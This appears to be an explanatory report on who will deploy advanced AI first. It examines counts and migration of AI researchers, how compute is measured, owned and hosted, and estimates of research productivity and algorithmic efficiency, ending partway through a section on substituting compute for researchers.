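# Who will deploy advanced AI first: the evidence on researchers, computing power, data and the chip supply chain

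## What decides who deploys advanced AI first

The research field, the key inputs and the supply chain determine which actors can develop and deploy advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers in AI governance, the study of the laws, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, call these conditions deployment parameters. They want to know which companies and countries will hold the most capable systems. Those actors will decide when to release the systems, how much to test them first and who may use them, so rules must reach those actors to have any effect.

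The framing goes back to *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which offered five candidates for the key inputs to AI progress: computing power, talent, data, insight and money. Dafoe wanted researchers to measure these inputs for each strategically important organization and country, and to track how fast the amounts change. He also asked how quickly an actor can buy them, and how easily a newcomer can enter the field or leapfrog the leaders. He was partly concerned about racing. When being first brings large gains, a developer with close rivals has reason to take less care before deploying a powerful system, so the number of rivals and the distance between them affect safety.

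Five years later, Maas's literature review *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) put these conditions in their own category. It separates three sorts of "strategic parameters", features of the world that determine what kind of problem AI governance faces. Technical parameters concern what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and how they might cause harm. Governance parameters concern when and how rules could work, given public opinion, existing law and the capacity of states. Deployment parameters concern "whose development decisions are to be governed". They include the size, productivity and geography of the research field, the distribution of inputs, the organization of the supply chain, the values and attitudes of developers, and progress in neighboring technologies such as cryptography. A company's caution is much harder to quantify than people, chips or factories.

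Maas treats differing views of such parameters as cruxes, meaning differences that lead to larger disagreements. Two people may agree about how dangerous advanced AI is but want different policies because one expects a few American companies to lead and the other expects dozens of groups in many countries to do so.

### How developers make and serve a model

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a computer adjusts until the model performs well. Making one takes three inputs. Researchers devise the methods and run the process. Data is the text, images and other material the model learns from. Compute is the computing power developers use to train models, run experiments and serve users.

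*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) uses a slightly different list. It names data, algorithms and compute as the technical inputs, with human expertise behind all three. The lists are much the same, since researchers produce algorithms (and what Dafoe calls insight), and money pays for everything else. People are still worth considering separately. The inventors of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, contributed a new idea in 2017 while using, as Sastry and colleagues note, about as much data and compute as was already available.

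In the design stage, researchers choose a model's size, structure and training data, and decide how many times it will go over each example. They then train the model on thousands of AI chips, which are processors suited to the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Huawei's Ascend. During training, a language model predicts the next word of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. This repeats across an enormous body of text. Developers then enhance the model, for instance by having people rate its answers and training it further on the ratings. In early 2024 this stage typically took much less compute than the main training run, though developers have since used a good deal more for it. In deployment, the developer loads copies of the finished model onto chips, and users send it requests.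 Producing a response is called inference.

Training models, running experiments and serving users all draw on much the same chips, so a developer with a fixed stock has to choose among them. A large training run occupies chips for weeks that could have served paying customers. Cutting experiments frees chips immediately, but researchers need experiments to find out which methods deserve a full training run. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that inference, which is running trained models to answer requests, took up most of the world's AI compute. A training run needs vastly more compute than a single response, but popular services handle so many requests that inference uses more in total. They cite an estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud business, but that figure is some years old and describes a cloud company's customers, so it is weak evidence about how a leading developer divides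 its chips now.

The overlap also gives whoever trains a model an advantage in deploying it. Dafoe pointed out that when training is much more expensive than running the result, the compute that trained a system can then run thousands of copies of it. A developer that can train a leading model therefore has the hardware to deploy it on a large scale when training ends, while a rival that obtained a copy of the weights would still need to find chips.

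How the inputs combine matters too. To illustrate one extreme, Dafoe uses the function

progress = min(X, Y, Z),

where X, Y and Z are the amounts of three inputs and the scarcest one sets the result. Suppose an actor has Y = 1 and Z = 1 but X = 0. Its progress is 0, and more of Y or Z changes nothing, while raising X to 1 lifts progress to 1 immediately. If AI development worked like this, a country could have more chips than anyone else and trail for want of researchers, then catch up abruptly once it hired them. At the opposite extreme the inputs are substitutes, and a company short of researchers can make up for it by running more experiments. Counting a single input is a reliable guide to who leads only if that input is the scarce one, or if the others come along with it.

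### Measuring compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the size of a training run, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed.

Developers own chips of many makes and generations, so the number of chips they own is a poor measure of their computing power. Analysts therefore convert the chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100s that would have the same computing power. The H100 was Nvidia's flagship chip in 2023. *AI Chip Sales*, a dataset from the research organization Epoch AI, converts each chip by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations it can perform per second with the H100's. On this measure, 10,000 chips that are each twice as fast as an H100 count as 20,000 H100e.

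With both units it is possible to work out how long a training run takes. Take a developer with 100,000 H100e and a planned run of 10^26 FLOP. (A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of runs above that size.) At about 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100e, the peak speed of the whole cluster is

100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 FLOP per second.

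No cluster sustains its peak, because chips spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. At 40% utilization the useful speed is 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, and the run takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days. With a tenth of the chips the same run would last more than nine months. A million H100e would finish it in about three days, provided that so many chips could work on one model without a drop in utilization, which becomes harder as clusters grow.

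The conversion is rough, partly because it depends on the precision a developer chooses. The figure of 10^15 operations per second is right for 16-bit arithmetic, but an H100 performs about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Peak arithmetic speed is also a poor guide to some kinds of inference, where memory and the links between chips often limit speed. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that accounts for both. Epoch estimated that capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If that is right, a count in H100e understates how quickly the capacity to deploy AI agents has been growing.

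### Designing, owning, using and hosting chips

A country's share of the world's AI chips can mean several things. Suppose Nvidia designs a chip in California and TSMC, a foundry (a company that manufactures chips for other firms), makes it in Taiwan. Microsoft buys the chip and installs it in a data center in the Netherlands, and a developer in Paris rents it to train a model. A table of national shares could credit the chip to the United States, where its designer and owner are based, to the Netherlands, where it is installed, or to France, where its user is based.

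When a company uses compute it doesn't own, it is usually renting it. A few companies are large enough to own their compute, but Sastry and colleagues found that most AI developers relied on cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three are hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers, as are Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. OpenAI and Anthropic both had partnerships with cloud companies in 2024. A ranking by ownership can therefore put a cloud company near the top because of chips that its customers use, and can miss a frontier developer, a company whose models are among the most capable at the time, because it owns few chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* therefore separates the compute that developers use for research, training and inference from the compute that companies own. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) describes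 the first edition, which covers only five developers, all American, partly because Epoch AI's researchers know the American industry better. The absence of Chinese developers is not evidence that they have little compute.

A data center's location is also a poor guide to who runs it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, many of them attempts by governments to bring compute under national control. American companies operated 18% of the projects, but those projects made up 48% of the total investment, which Richardson and colleagues used as a stand-in for computing capacity. They could not identify the operators of projects worth another 36% of the investment, so the American share within the sample may well be higher. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and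 Wú (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, break the question of which country controls compute into three: how much of it is on a country's territory, the nationality of the data centers' owners, and the nationality of the chip vendors.

### When AI is governable

AI development is governable to the extent that someone can see the activity, set terms for it and enforce those terms, which Sastry and colleagues call visibility, allocation and enforcement. A government might learn of a large training run from a cloud company's report, require safety tests before the model's release, and order the cloud company to cut off a developer that refuses. The requirement would achieve little without the report or a way to enforce it. Sastry and colleagues consider compute the input best suited to governance because chips can be detected and counted, access to them can be denied, and their supply chain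 is concentrated, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. These powers can also be used badly, and Sastry and colleagues warn that they can threaten privacy and concentrate power.

A government has some influence over AI if its companies design or own the chips, or if the chips are on its territory. The designer's government can restrict exports of new chips, but this does little about chips already abroad. Richardson and colleagues see influence over the companies that operate data centers as a complement to export controls. International law recognizes a state's claim to regulate what happens on its territory and what its citizens and companies do abroad. In the example above, the Dutch government could claim authority over the data center while the American government claimed authority over Microsoft. Richardson and colleagues stress that neither claim amounts to control,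 which depends on the state's power to enforce its demands, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments.

Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, put more weight on territory. A state can more easily impose its rules on compute it hosts, because enforcing a law abroad is difficult and other states may contest it. They think this could matter most for countries that have neither leading developers like those in the United States nor a market as important to those developers as the European Union's. The figures on foreign operators weaken this argument but don't refute it. A host government can shut down a data center whoever runs it. But it will probably need the operator's help to find out what a customer is computing there or to stop one customer without affecting the others, and the operator may also have to answer to another government.

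### Kinds of evidence

Researchers have measured this in very different ways. Some count scientists and follow their careers, estimate how much progress a given research effort yields, or audit the data that developers train on. Others study chip factories, company accounts, data centers and registers of published models. Still others examine what happened after governments restricted trade, build formal models of races, or study trials of rules. These studies can reach different answers about who leads without any of them being wrong, because they count different things at different dates. For example, Lehdonvirta and colleagues took a census of six large cloud providers in October 2023. China had 27 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centers) that offered GPUs, and the United States had 22. But eight of the American regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training,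 and none of the Chinese regions did. Neither comparison includes the number of chips in each region, which the providers keep secret, or the nationality of the developers renting them.

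## Counts of AI researchers and their movements

No register of AI researchers exists, so analysts count them from public sources such as conference papers, patents and LinkedIn profiles. The total depends largely on the source. One leading conference has thousands of authors, while a search of career profiles finds hundreds of thousands of AI workers in the United States alone. Analysts also seem to disagree about whether the United States is losing its researchers, partly because some track people who already work there and others track new arrivals.

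### Authors at the leading conferences

Researchers in machine learning, the branch of AI behind today's models, publish much of their best work at a few annual conferences. NeurIPS is perhaps the most prestigious, and in 2019 it accepted only about a fifth of submissions. MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute, therefore used NeurIPS authors as a sample of the world's top researchers in its 2020 Global AI Talent Tracker. Matt Sheehan, who co-authored the tracker, later revisited it with a colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) explains that the original team drew 175 papers at random from the 1,428 at the 2019 conference and identified their 675 authors. The team then searched LinkedIn and personal websites to find where each author had studied and worked, and used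 the country of an author's first degree as a proxy for country of origin.

The United States led the field largely because it attracted graduates from other countries. About 29% of the authors had first degrees from China, 20% from the United States and 17% from Europe. But 59% worked or studied at American institutions, and only 11% at Chinese ones. Of those with Chinese first degrees, 56% were at American institutions and 37% at Chinese ones.

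MacroPolo repeated the study with authors from NeurIPS 2022. By then, nearly half had earned their first degrees in China, Sheehan and Zhuang report. About 18% had earned theirs in the United States, according to OODA Loop. The share at Chinese institutions had risen from 11% to 28%, and the share at American institutions had fallen from 59% to 42%.

City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* summarizes The Economist's figures for NeurIPS 2025. It reports that half of the researchers began their "careers" in China, up from 29% in 2019. The 29% is the tracker's figure for first degrees, so the comparison is probably about education. Nearly 70% of the researchers with Chinese first degrees were still in China. Multiplying the two shares suggests that roughly 35% of the researchers in 2025 had Chinese first degrees and worked in China, against about 11% in 2019 by the same calculation.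 City AM also reports that the share remaining in China had more than doubled since 2019. Compared with Sheehan and Zhuang's 37%, it had slightly less than doubled, perhaps because the two analyses define a researcher's location differently.

Sampling error can't explain a change this large. Co-authors often come from the same university, so the 675 authors in the 2019 sample provide less information than 675 people drawn independently. But even if they counted as only 175 independent people, one for each paper, the margin of error around 29% would be about seven percentage points.

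A larger problem is that the conference has grown. NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. That is 3.7 times as many as it accepted in 2019. A country can therefore lose share while its researchers produce more papers. If the American share had halved to 30% by 2025, American institutions would still have accounted for the equivalent of about 1,590 papers, up from about 840 in 2019. The shares show that China's research community grew faster than America's, but America's may have grown too.

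Other analysts count researchers' affiliations instead of tracing their biographies. AI World counted every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025, which removes sampling error but doesn't show where the researchers came from. KrASIA reports that Tsinghua University in Beijing ranked first, followed by Google, Peking University and the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. A similar analysis of ICLR, another leading conference, spread on social media in 2026. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports that mainland Chinese institutions accounted for about 44% of the total among the top 50 contributors, and Hong Kong for another 7.7%. These figures cover only the top 50 institutions, so they don't show that China produced more than half of all the papers, as some readers concluded. Such a count favors countries whose researchers work at a few large universities over those whose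 researchers are spread among many small ones.

### Following the same people

Each edition of a conference study takes a new sample, so comparing editions can't distinguish researchers who left a country from newcomers who never went there. Sheehan and Zhuang therefore followed up the 2019 sample. Of its 675 authors, 100 had first degrees from Chinese universities and were studying or working at American institutions at the time. Eighty-seven of them were still at American institutions in 2025, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

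This is good evidence against a mass return to China. If the 100 were a random draw from all such researchers, the true share remaining would probably lie between 79% and 92%. Sheehan and Zhuang note that about 90% of Chinese researchers who came to the United States for doctorates have historically stayed long term, so the figure for AI looks fairly normal despite years of visa delays and suspicion of Chinese scientists. The evidence is slightly weaker because the study classifies employers by where they are headquartered, so a researcher who moved to an American company's laboratory in Beijing would still count as being at an American institution.

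Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were in doctoral or postdoctoral positions. The ten who went to China were unusually prominent. Two founded companies, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, had earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2023 he started Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars and develops the Kimi models, among the strongest open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). A headcount gives Yang's move the same weight as a postdoctoral researcher's, but his probably matters more to who will deploy advanced AI first than most of the other nine moves combined.

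The follow-up covers only researchers who had reached an American institution by 2019, so it can't show what happened to the next generation. The conference figures suggest that fewer have followed. In 2019, 56% of the NeurIPS authors with Chinese first degrees were at American institutions. If nearly 70% were in China in 2025, the American share can have been at most about 30%. According to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech*, the team behind the model that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released in January 2025 was educated entirely in China. If that is right, no study of returning researchers could have included them. The United States has kept most of the Chinese researchers it had but is attracting a smaller proportion of the new ones.

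### Career profiles

Most people who work on AI never publish at NeurIPS. To include them, *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the European think tank Interface, starts from about 616 million career records that the company Revelio Labs assembled from public profiles, job postings and similar sources. Interface found about 1.6 million AI workers in these records and sorted them into three tiers. Tier 0 contains people who know about AI but work in non-technical or neighboring jobs. Tier 1 contains software developers and data scientists who don't build advanced AI systems themselves. Tier 2 contains people whose jobs involve developing, applying or researching deep learning, the technique behind current AI models.

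India has the most people in tiers 0 and 1, but the United States has the most in Tier 2. Germany has about 117,000 people across the three tiers, about 17,000 of them in Tier 2. China is missing from these counts because few people there use the platforms from which Revelio collects profiles. Digital Science, a company that analyzes research data, estimates that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined, according to City AM.

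Interface used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to sort the profiles. Its classifications matched human judgment on 80% of a test set of 100 profiles, but with a test that small, the true accuracy could be from about 71% to 87%. Interface argues that errors on individuals matter less for national totals, which is reasonable if the errors cancel out, but they may not for a small category. If 150 of 1,000 profiles belong in Tier 2, and the model misses 20% of them and wrongly adds 10% of the other 850, it reports 205 people (120 correct and 85 wrong), which is 37% too many. A modest change in either error rate between two years would then look like large-scale migration.

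Some of the reported changes look too large to be migration. According to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out*, Interface's profile data show the number of AI researchers and engineers rising in one year by 65% in Germany, 87% in the Netherlands and 117% in Italy, and falling by 45% in France. Science|Business cautions that methodology may explain some of this. French long-term talent visas also fell in 2025, but by only 7.9%.

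The same caution applies to Interface's finding that the share of the American AI workforce with Chinese degrees fell from 10.6% in April 2024 to 7.7% in September 2025, while the share with Indian degrees rose from 15.6% to 19.0%. Departures alone are unlikely to explain a drop of more than a quarter in 17 months, given Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only 13 of 100 Chinese researchers left American institutions in six years. The two groups differ, since Interface includes many people who would never publish at NeurIPS, and a share also falls when other groups grow.

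The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), uses profiles from Zeki, a company that looks for people who have contributed to AI research, data repositories or new models. Zeki finds 220,520 such "authors and inventors" in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany. The report gives a total of 658,000, excluding China. Zeki calls all of them "top" talent, but its definition is broad, since only 42% of those in the United States and about 19% of those in India hold doctorates.

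The table compares these counts with a broader one from the consultancy BCG, whose *Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (2025) puts the American AI workforce at 488,000.

| Source | Who counts as an AI researcher or worker | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan and Zhuang, on MacroPolo's tracker | Authors of papers at NeurIPS 2019 | 675 in the sample, or about 5,500 scaled up to the whole conference |
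| Interface, Tier 2 | People whose jobs involve deep learning | About 17,000 in Germany |
| Stanford HAI, with Zeki data | Contributors to research, data repositories or new models | 48,520 in Germany; 220,520 in the United States |
| Interface, all tiers | Also software and data professionals and people who know about AI | About 117,000 in Germany; 1.6 million in 84 countries |
| BCG | The overall AI workforce | 488,000 in the United States |

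The German figures are all for 2025, but the largest is about seven times the smallest. The most useful figure depends on the activity. Inventing a new training method takes people like the NeurIPS authors, who are few. Deploying a finished model across an economy takes software engineers and data specialists, so India's large workforce is more relevant there than its small share of elite papers suggests. Headcounts also don't measure how much each researcher gets done, which depends on compute and increasingly on help from AI systems.

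### Has migration to the United States fallen by 89%?

Stanford HAI says the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has dropped by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. Its chart, however, plots net flow (arrivals minus departures), which for the United States peaks at 324.6 in 2022 and falls to 26.0 in 2025.

The percentages probably come from this series, which would put the 2017 value at about 236 and the 2024 value at about 130. On those figures, net migration to the United States rose by more than a third from 2017 to 2022 and then fell by 92%. Someone who read only the headline would probably think the decline began in 2017.

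Net flow can also fall without a drop in arrivals. If 1,000 researchers move to a country each month and 675 leave, the net flow is 325. If departures then rise to 974 and arrivals stay the same, the net flow drops to 26, a fall of 92%. That country would need different policies, ones aimed at keeping people. Without separate figures for arrivals and departures, the chart doesn't show that fewer researchers are moving to the United States.

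The figures appear to be monthly averages over twelve months. If so, the United States had a net gain of about 3,900 people in the year to the 2022 peak and about 310 in the year to the 2025 figure. Zeki's pool for the United States contains more than 220,000 people, so even the peak gain was less than 2% of the pool. The United States still had the largest net gain in 2025 of the 21 countries Zeki covers, and India had the largest net loss, at 16.9 people a month.

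The most recent values are also the least reliable. People often update their profiles months after a move, and until they do, Zeki carries forward their last known country. Someone who moved from Toronto to Seattle in the summer of 2025 might still be counted in Canada. The counts of both arrivals and departures are therefore too low in the latest months, which pulls the net figure toward zero even if actual migration hasn't changed. Zeki smooths the series with a 12-month average, but this can't add the missing moves.

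This may have happened before. Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* reported on Zeki's April 2025 study, which already had the United States at "break even", with as many top researchers leaving as arriving. Yet the later series in Stanford HAI's report is still positive for 2025 and implies a gain of about 130 a month for 2024. Late updates could have raised the earlier figures, though Zeki may also have changed the group it tracks, since Zeki Data's *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025) refers to 800,000 people rather than 658,000. The same release predicted that India would become a consumer of top AI talent in 2025 instead of a provider, which the figures for that year contradict. Zeki sells talent data, so it has some commercial interest in dramatic findings.

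Evidence from outside AI is mixed. BCG found that international moves by highly skilled workers in all fields fell by 8.5% in the year to August 2025, but that the United States remained the leading destination and its inflows grew. A later edition, BCG's *Top Talent Tracker* (2026), reports that moves by people with doctorates fell by 19% and that English-speaking destinations lost ground. American net gains of AI researchers have probably fallen since 2022, but the 89% figure is not a reliable measure of how far they fell, and it is even less reliable for dating the start of the fall.

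### American visa policy since 2025

Several policy changes could reduce the inflow further. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee on H-1B visas, which employers use to hire skilled foreign workers. The administration also stopped issuing immigrant, student and exchange visas to nationals of certain countries and later extended the list, according to Interface. It proposed admitting international students only for fixed periods. Interface expects this would keep many of them from using Optional Practical Training, a program that lets foreign students work in the United States for up to three years after they graduate.

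Foreign researchers often come to the United States as students, so a fall in student arrivals may be the earliest sign of a fall in researchers. Arrivals of Indian students fell by 46% in a year and those of Chinese students by 26%, according to Interface. These figures cover all subjects, and the administration cut science funding at the same time, so they don't isolate the effect of visas. But AI is heavily exposed to such a decline, since non-residents make up 67% of graduates from American master's programs in AI-related software fields, and foreigners make up a similar share of the top AI researchers at American institutions.

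None of the migration figures above can measure the effect of the new rules. Interface collected its data in September 2025, the month the administration announced the H-1B fee. Zeki's series had been falling since 2022, well before any of the changes. Interface says visa policies are visibly reshaping where AI workers go, but also that the full effect on the workforce will take years to appear. Its data fit the second statement better. A convincing study would compare foreign researchers who needed a new visa after September 2025 with similar researchers who didn't, such as permanent residents, and test whether the first group took fewer American jobs.

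The closest precedent is the China Initiative, a Justice Department program against economic espionage that began in 2018. Interface cites a 75% increase in departures of scientists of Chinese descent after it started. This is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's result because a low departure rate that rises by 75% is still low. For example, if the share of a group leaving over some period rose from 4% to 7%, departures would be up 75%, but 93% of the group would still have stayed. Hostile policy can drive out a substantial number of scientists without reversing a country's overall position, at least among those who have already settled.

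### Papers, citations and patents by country

Another approach is to count publications rather than researchers. Stanford HAI classified papers in OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly publications, and credited each paper once to every country with an author on it. In 2024 China accounted for 17.8% of AI publications, Europe for 11.1%, India for 7.6% and the United States for 7.3%. China also received 20.6% of citations, compared with 19.5% for Europe and 12.6% for the United States.

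However, the country was unknown for 39.3% of the publications. If these papers are distributed among countries in the same way as the rest, China's share is about 29% and the American share about 12%. The American share of publications fell by three percentage points in the same year that the unknown share jumped, while the American share of citations barely changed. Missing data may therefore explain much of the apparent decline. The count also covers only papers in English, which leaves out some Chinese research.

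China's lead narrows or reverses when the counts are filtered for quality. Among the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year, the number with an American author fell from 64 for 2021 to 46 for 2024, while the number with a Chinese author rose from 33 to 41. The 2024 figures could change as citations accumulate.

The gap between volume and influence is widest for patents. China accounted for 74% of the AI patents granted in 2024 and the United States for 12%, but American patents received 52% of the citations that later patents made to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 30%. Both comparisons are imperfect. Stanford HAI assigns a patent to the country whose patent office first granted it, so an American company's invention can count as Chinese. The citation figures favor the United States because its share of patents was much higher a decade ago and older patents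 have had longer to collect citations. Inventors also tend to cite patents from their own country.

These counts are good evidence that China has a very large research base. They are weaker evidence about who can build the most capable systems, because companies produce only 11% of AI publications (universities produce 68%) but release over 90% of the models Epoch AI considers notable.

### Researchers at the frontier developers

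Leading companies now withhold much of their work. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as training code and dataset sizes for several of their largest models. Companies working without academic partners produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. The decline is smaller when joint papers are included, and Google's researchers contributed to seven of the top 100 for 2024. Still, a researcher who leaves a university for a company that publishes little will gradually disappear from studies based on conference papers. Such studies can wrongly count a move from Stanford to OpenAI as the loss of an American researcher.

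This probably biases comparisons between the United States and China. Some leading Chinese developers still publish prominently, and a researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers at NeurIPS 2025, according to AI World. If American frontier developers hold back more of their research than Chinese ones do, conference shares overstate how far China has caught up at the frontier. American companies do still publish some of their research, and Google placed second at the same conference.

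National counts also don't show how researchers are divided among companies, and none of these studies gives a staff total for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. In Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, 41 Chinese researchers worked for American companies in 2025, and more than half of them were at seven firms: Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla. The sample is small, and only some of these firms develop frontier models, but the figures suggest that elite researchers in American industry are concentrated in a few companies.

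Employers behave as if a few people matter a great deal. According to an opinion column on Magzter, Meta recruited 12 researchers for its new Superintelligence Labs and reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to senior staff at rival companies. Eight of the 12 had graduated from universities in mainland China before pursuing careers abroad. Meta chose these people individually, so they aren't a representative sample. Some of them moved from one American company to another, which doesn't change a count of researchers by country but could affect which company builds the next leading model.

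## Statistical estimates of research productivity

Research communities of the same size can progress at very different speeds, so economists split a field's growth into two factors, the effective number of researchers and the productivity of each. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured both for a range of industries, products and firms, and found that research effort had risen substantially while productivity had fallen sharply. Its best-known case is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but by the time of the study each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so the average researcher's contribution to the growth rate had fallen by a factor of more than 18.

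### The idea production function

Economists model this with an idea production function. A simple version is

ΔA = θ × A^φ × L^λ,

where A is the level of technology, ΔA is the improvement in a year, L is the number of researchers and θ is a constant.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is 0.5, a field needs four times as many to double its progress, perhaps because people duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 0, a fixed group of researchers improves a technology by the same absolute amount every year, so when the technology has doubled, its percentage growth rate has halved. Whenever φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find in this sense, and steady growth requires more and more researchers.

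When growth is steady, technology grows λ/(1 − φ) times as fast as research effort. This ratio, the return to research, can be high even where research productivity has collapsed. Over about 45 years, chip density doubled about 22 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of density. Chip companies had to hire those researchers, but if a technology could do the research itself, and each doubling of the technology also doubled the supply of researchers, any return above 1 would make progress accelerate.

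### How fast algorithmic efficiency improves

For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls. If developers can train an equally good model with a third of the compute a year later, efficiency has tripled.

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted a statistical model to data on 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to predict text at a given level of accuracy halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of nearly 3x a year. The estimate covers only the main training run (pre-training), not the later stages (post-training).

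Models reach near-perfect scores on most tests within a few years, so no single test covers a long period. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting models and tests on one numerical scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. The method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gave a main estimate of 6x a year, with a range from 2x to 50x across families of models.

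The highest of these figures comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. It draws a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that needed the least training compute for their capability, and finds a gain of 16x to 60x a year, including post-training.

Anson Ho, who worked on two of these estimates, reviewed the literature in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). His best guess is 10x, and he puts 80% probability on a figure between 2x and 50x.

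The table converts each rate into the time before a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could train a model as good as the leader's current one. The calculation assumes the smaller developer knows all the latest methods.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3x | 25 months |
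| Ho and colleagues | Mostly pre-training | 6x | 15 months |
| Anson Ho's best guess | All training | 10x | 12 months |
| MIRI | Catch-up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 16x to 60x | 7 to 10 months |

The leader will have advanced by then, so these figures estimate the lag, not when the gap will close. The same decline gradually brings the compute needed for a given capability below any legal threshold fixed in FLOP.

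### Why the estimates differ

Part of the difference is real, because MIRI measured how little compute followers needed to match a capability that someone had already reached, and followers can use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DistilBERT, an early example that Anson Ho describes, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. Counting only the small model's compute gives an efficiency gain of more than thirtyfold, although the small model couldn't have existed without the large one. A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so it can't use distillation to go further.

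The data are also thin. Developers rarely disclose training compute, and a trend fitted to only a few models can be badly wrong. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or more than 240 million, in a year. A larger sample doesn't remove every problem. One of Ho's own estimates assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date, and the economist Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

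Several other figures fall near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, all between about 3x and 4x a year. They offer limited independent confirmation, because one is the eight-month halving time again, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from falling prices for open models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides a better check. It reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year. However, GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and progress at its scale may be slower than at the frontier.

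Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found direct evidence of such a difference. They trained modern transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, with various amounts of compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy text-prediction target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Ho expresses the same result in terms of compute, with the transformer's advantage rising from 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Between those points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6.

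Developers may have got most of their measured yearly gains by applying a few old ideas at ever larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the switch to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and training data. A company with little compute could understand both ideas fully and still gain much less from them.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the level of the field's methods and T is training compute. If A = 100, a developer with T = 10 has a capability of 100 and one with T = 100 has a capability of 10,000. Ten times the compute therefore yields a hundred times the capability, and better methods wouldn't help the smaller developer at all.

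The real relationship is less extreme, and the experiments were small. Gundlach and colleagues used no more than 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated to 10^23, which is 100,000 times as much. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that developers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they were planning such runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that need less of it. Better training data may also explain much of the progress, and small developers might be able to get some of those gains.

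### Whether compute can replace researchers

Economists often describe the trade-off between researchers and chips for their experiments with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

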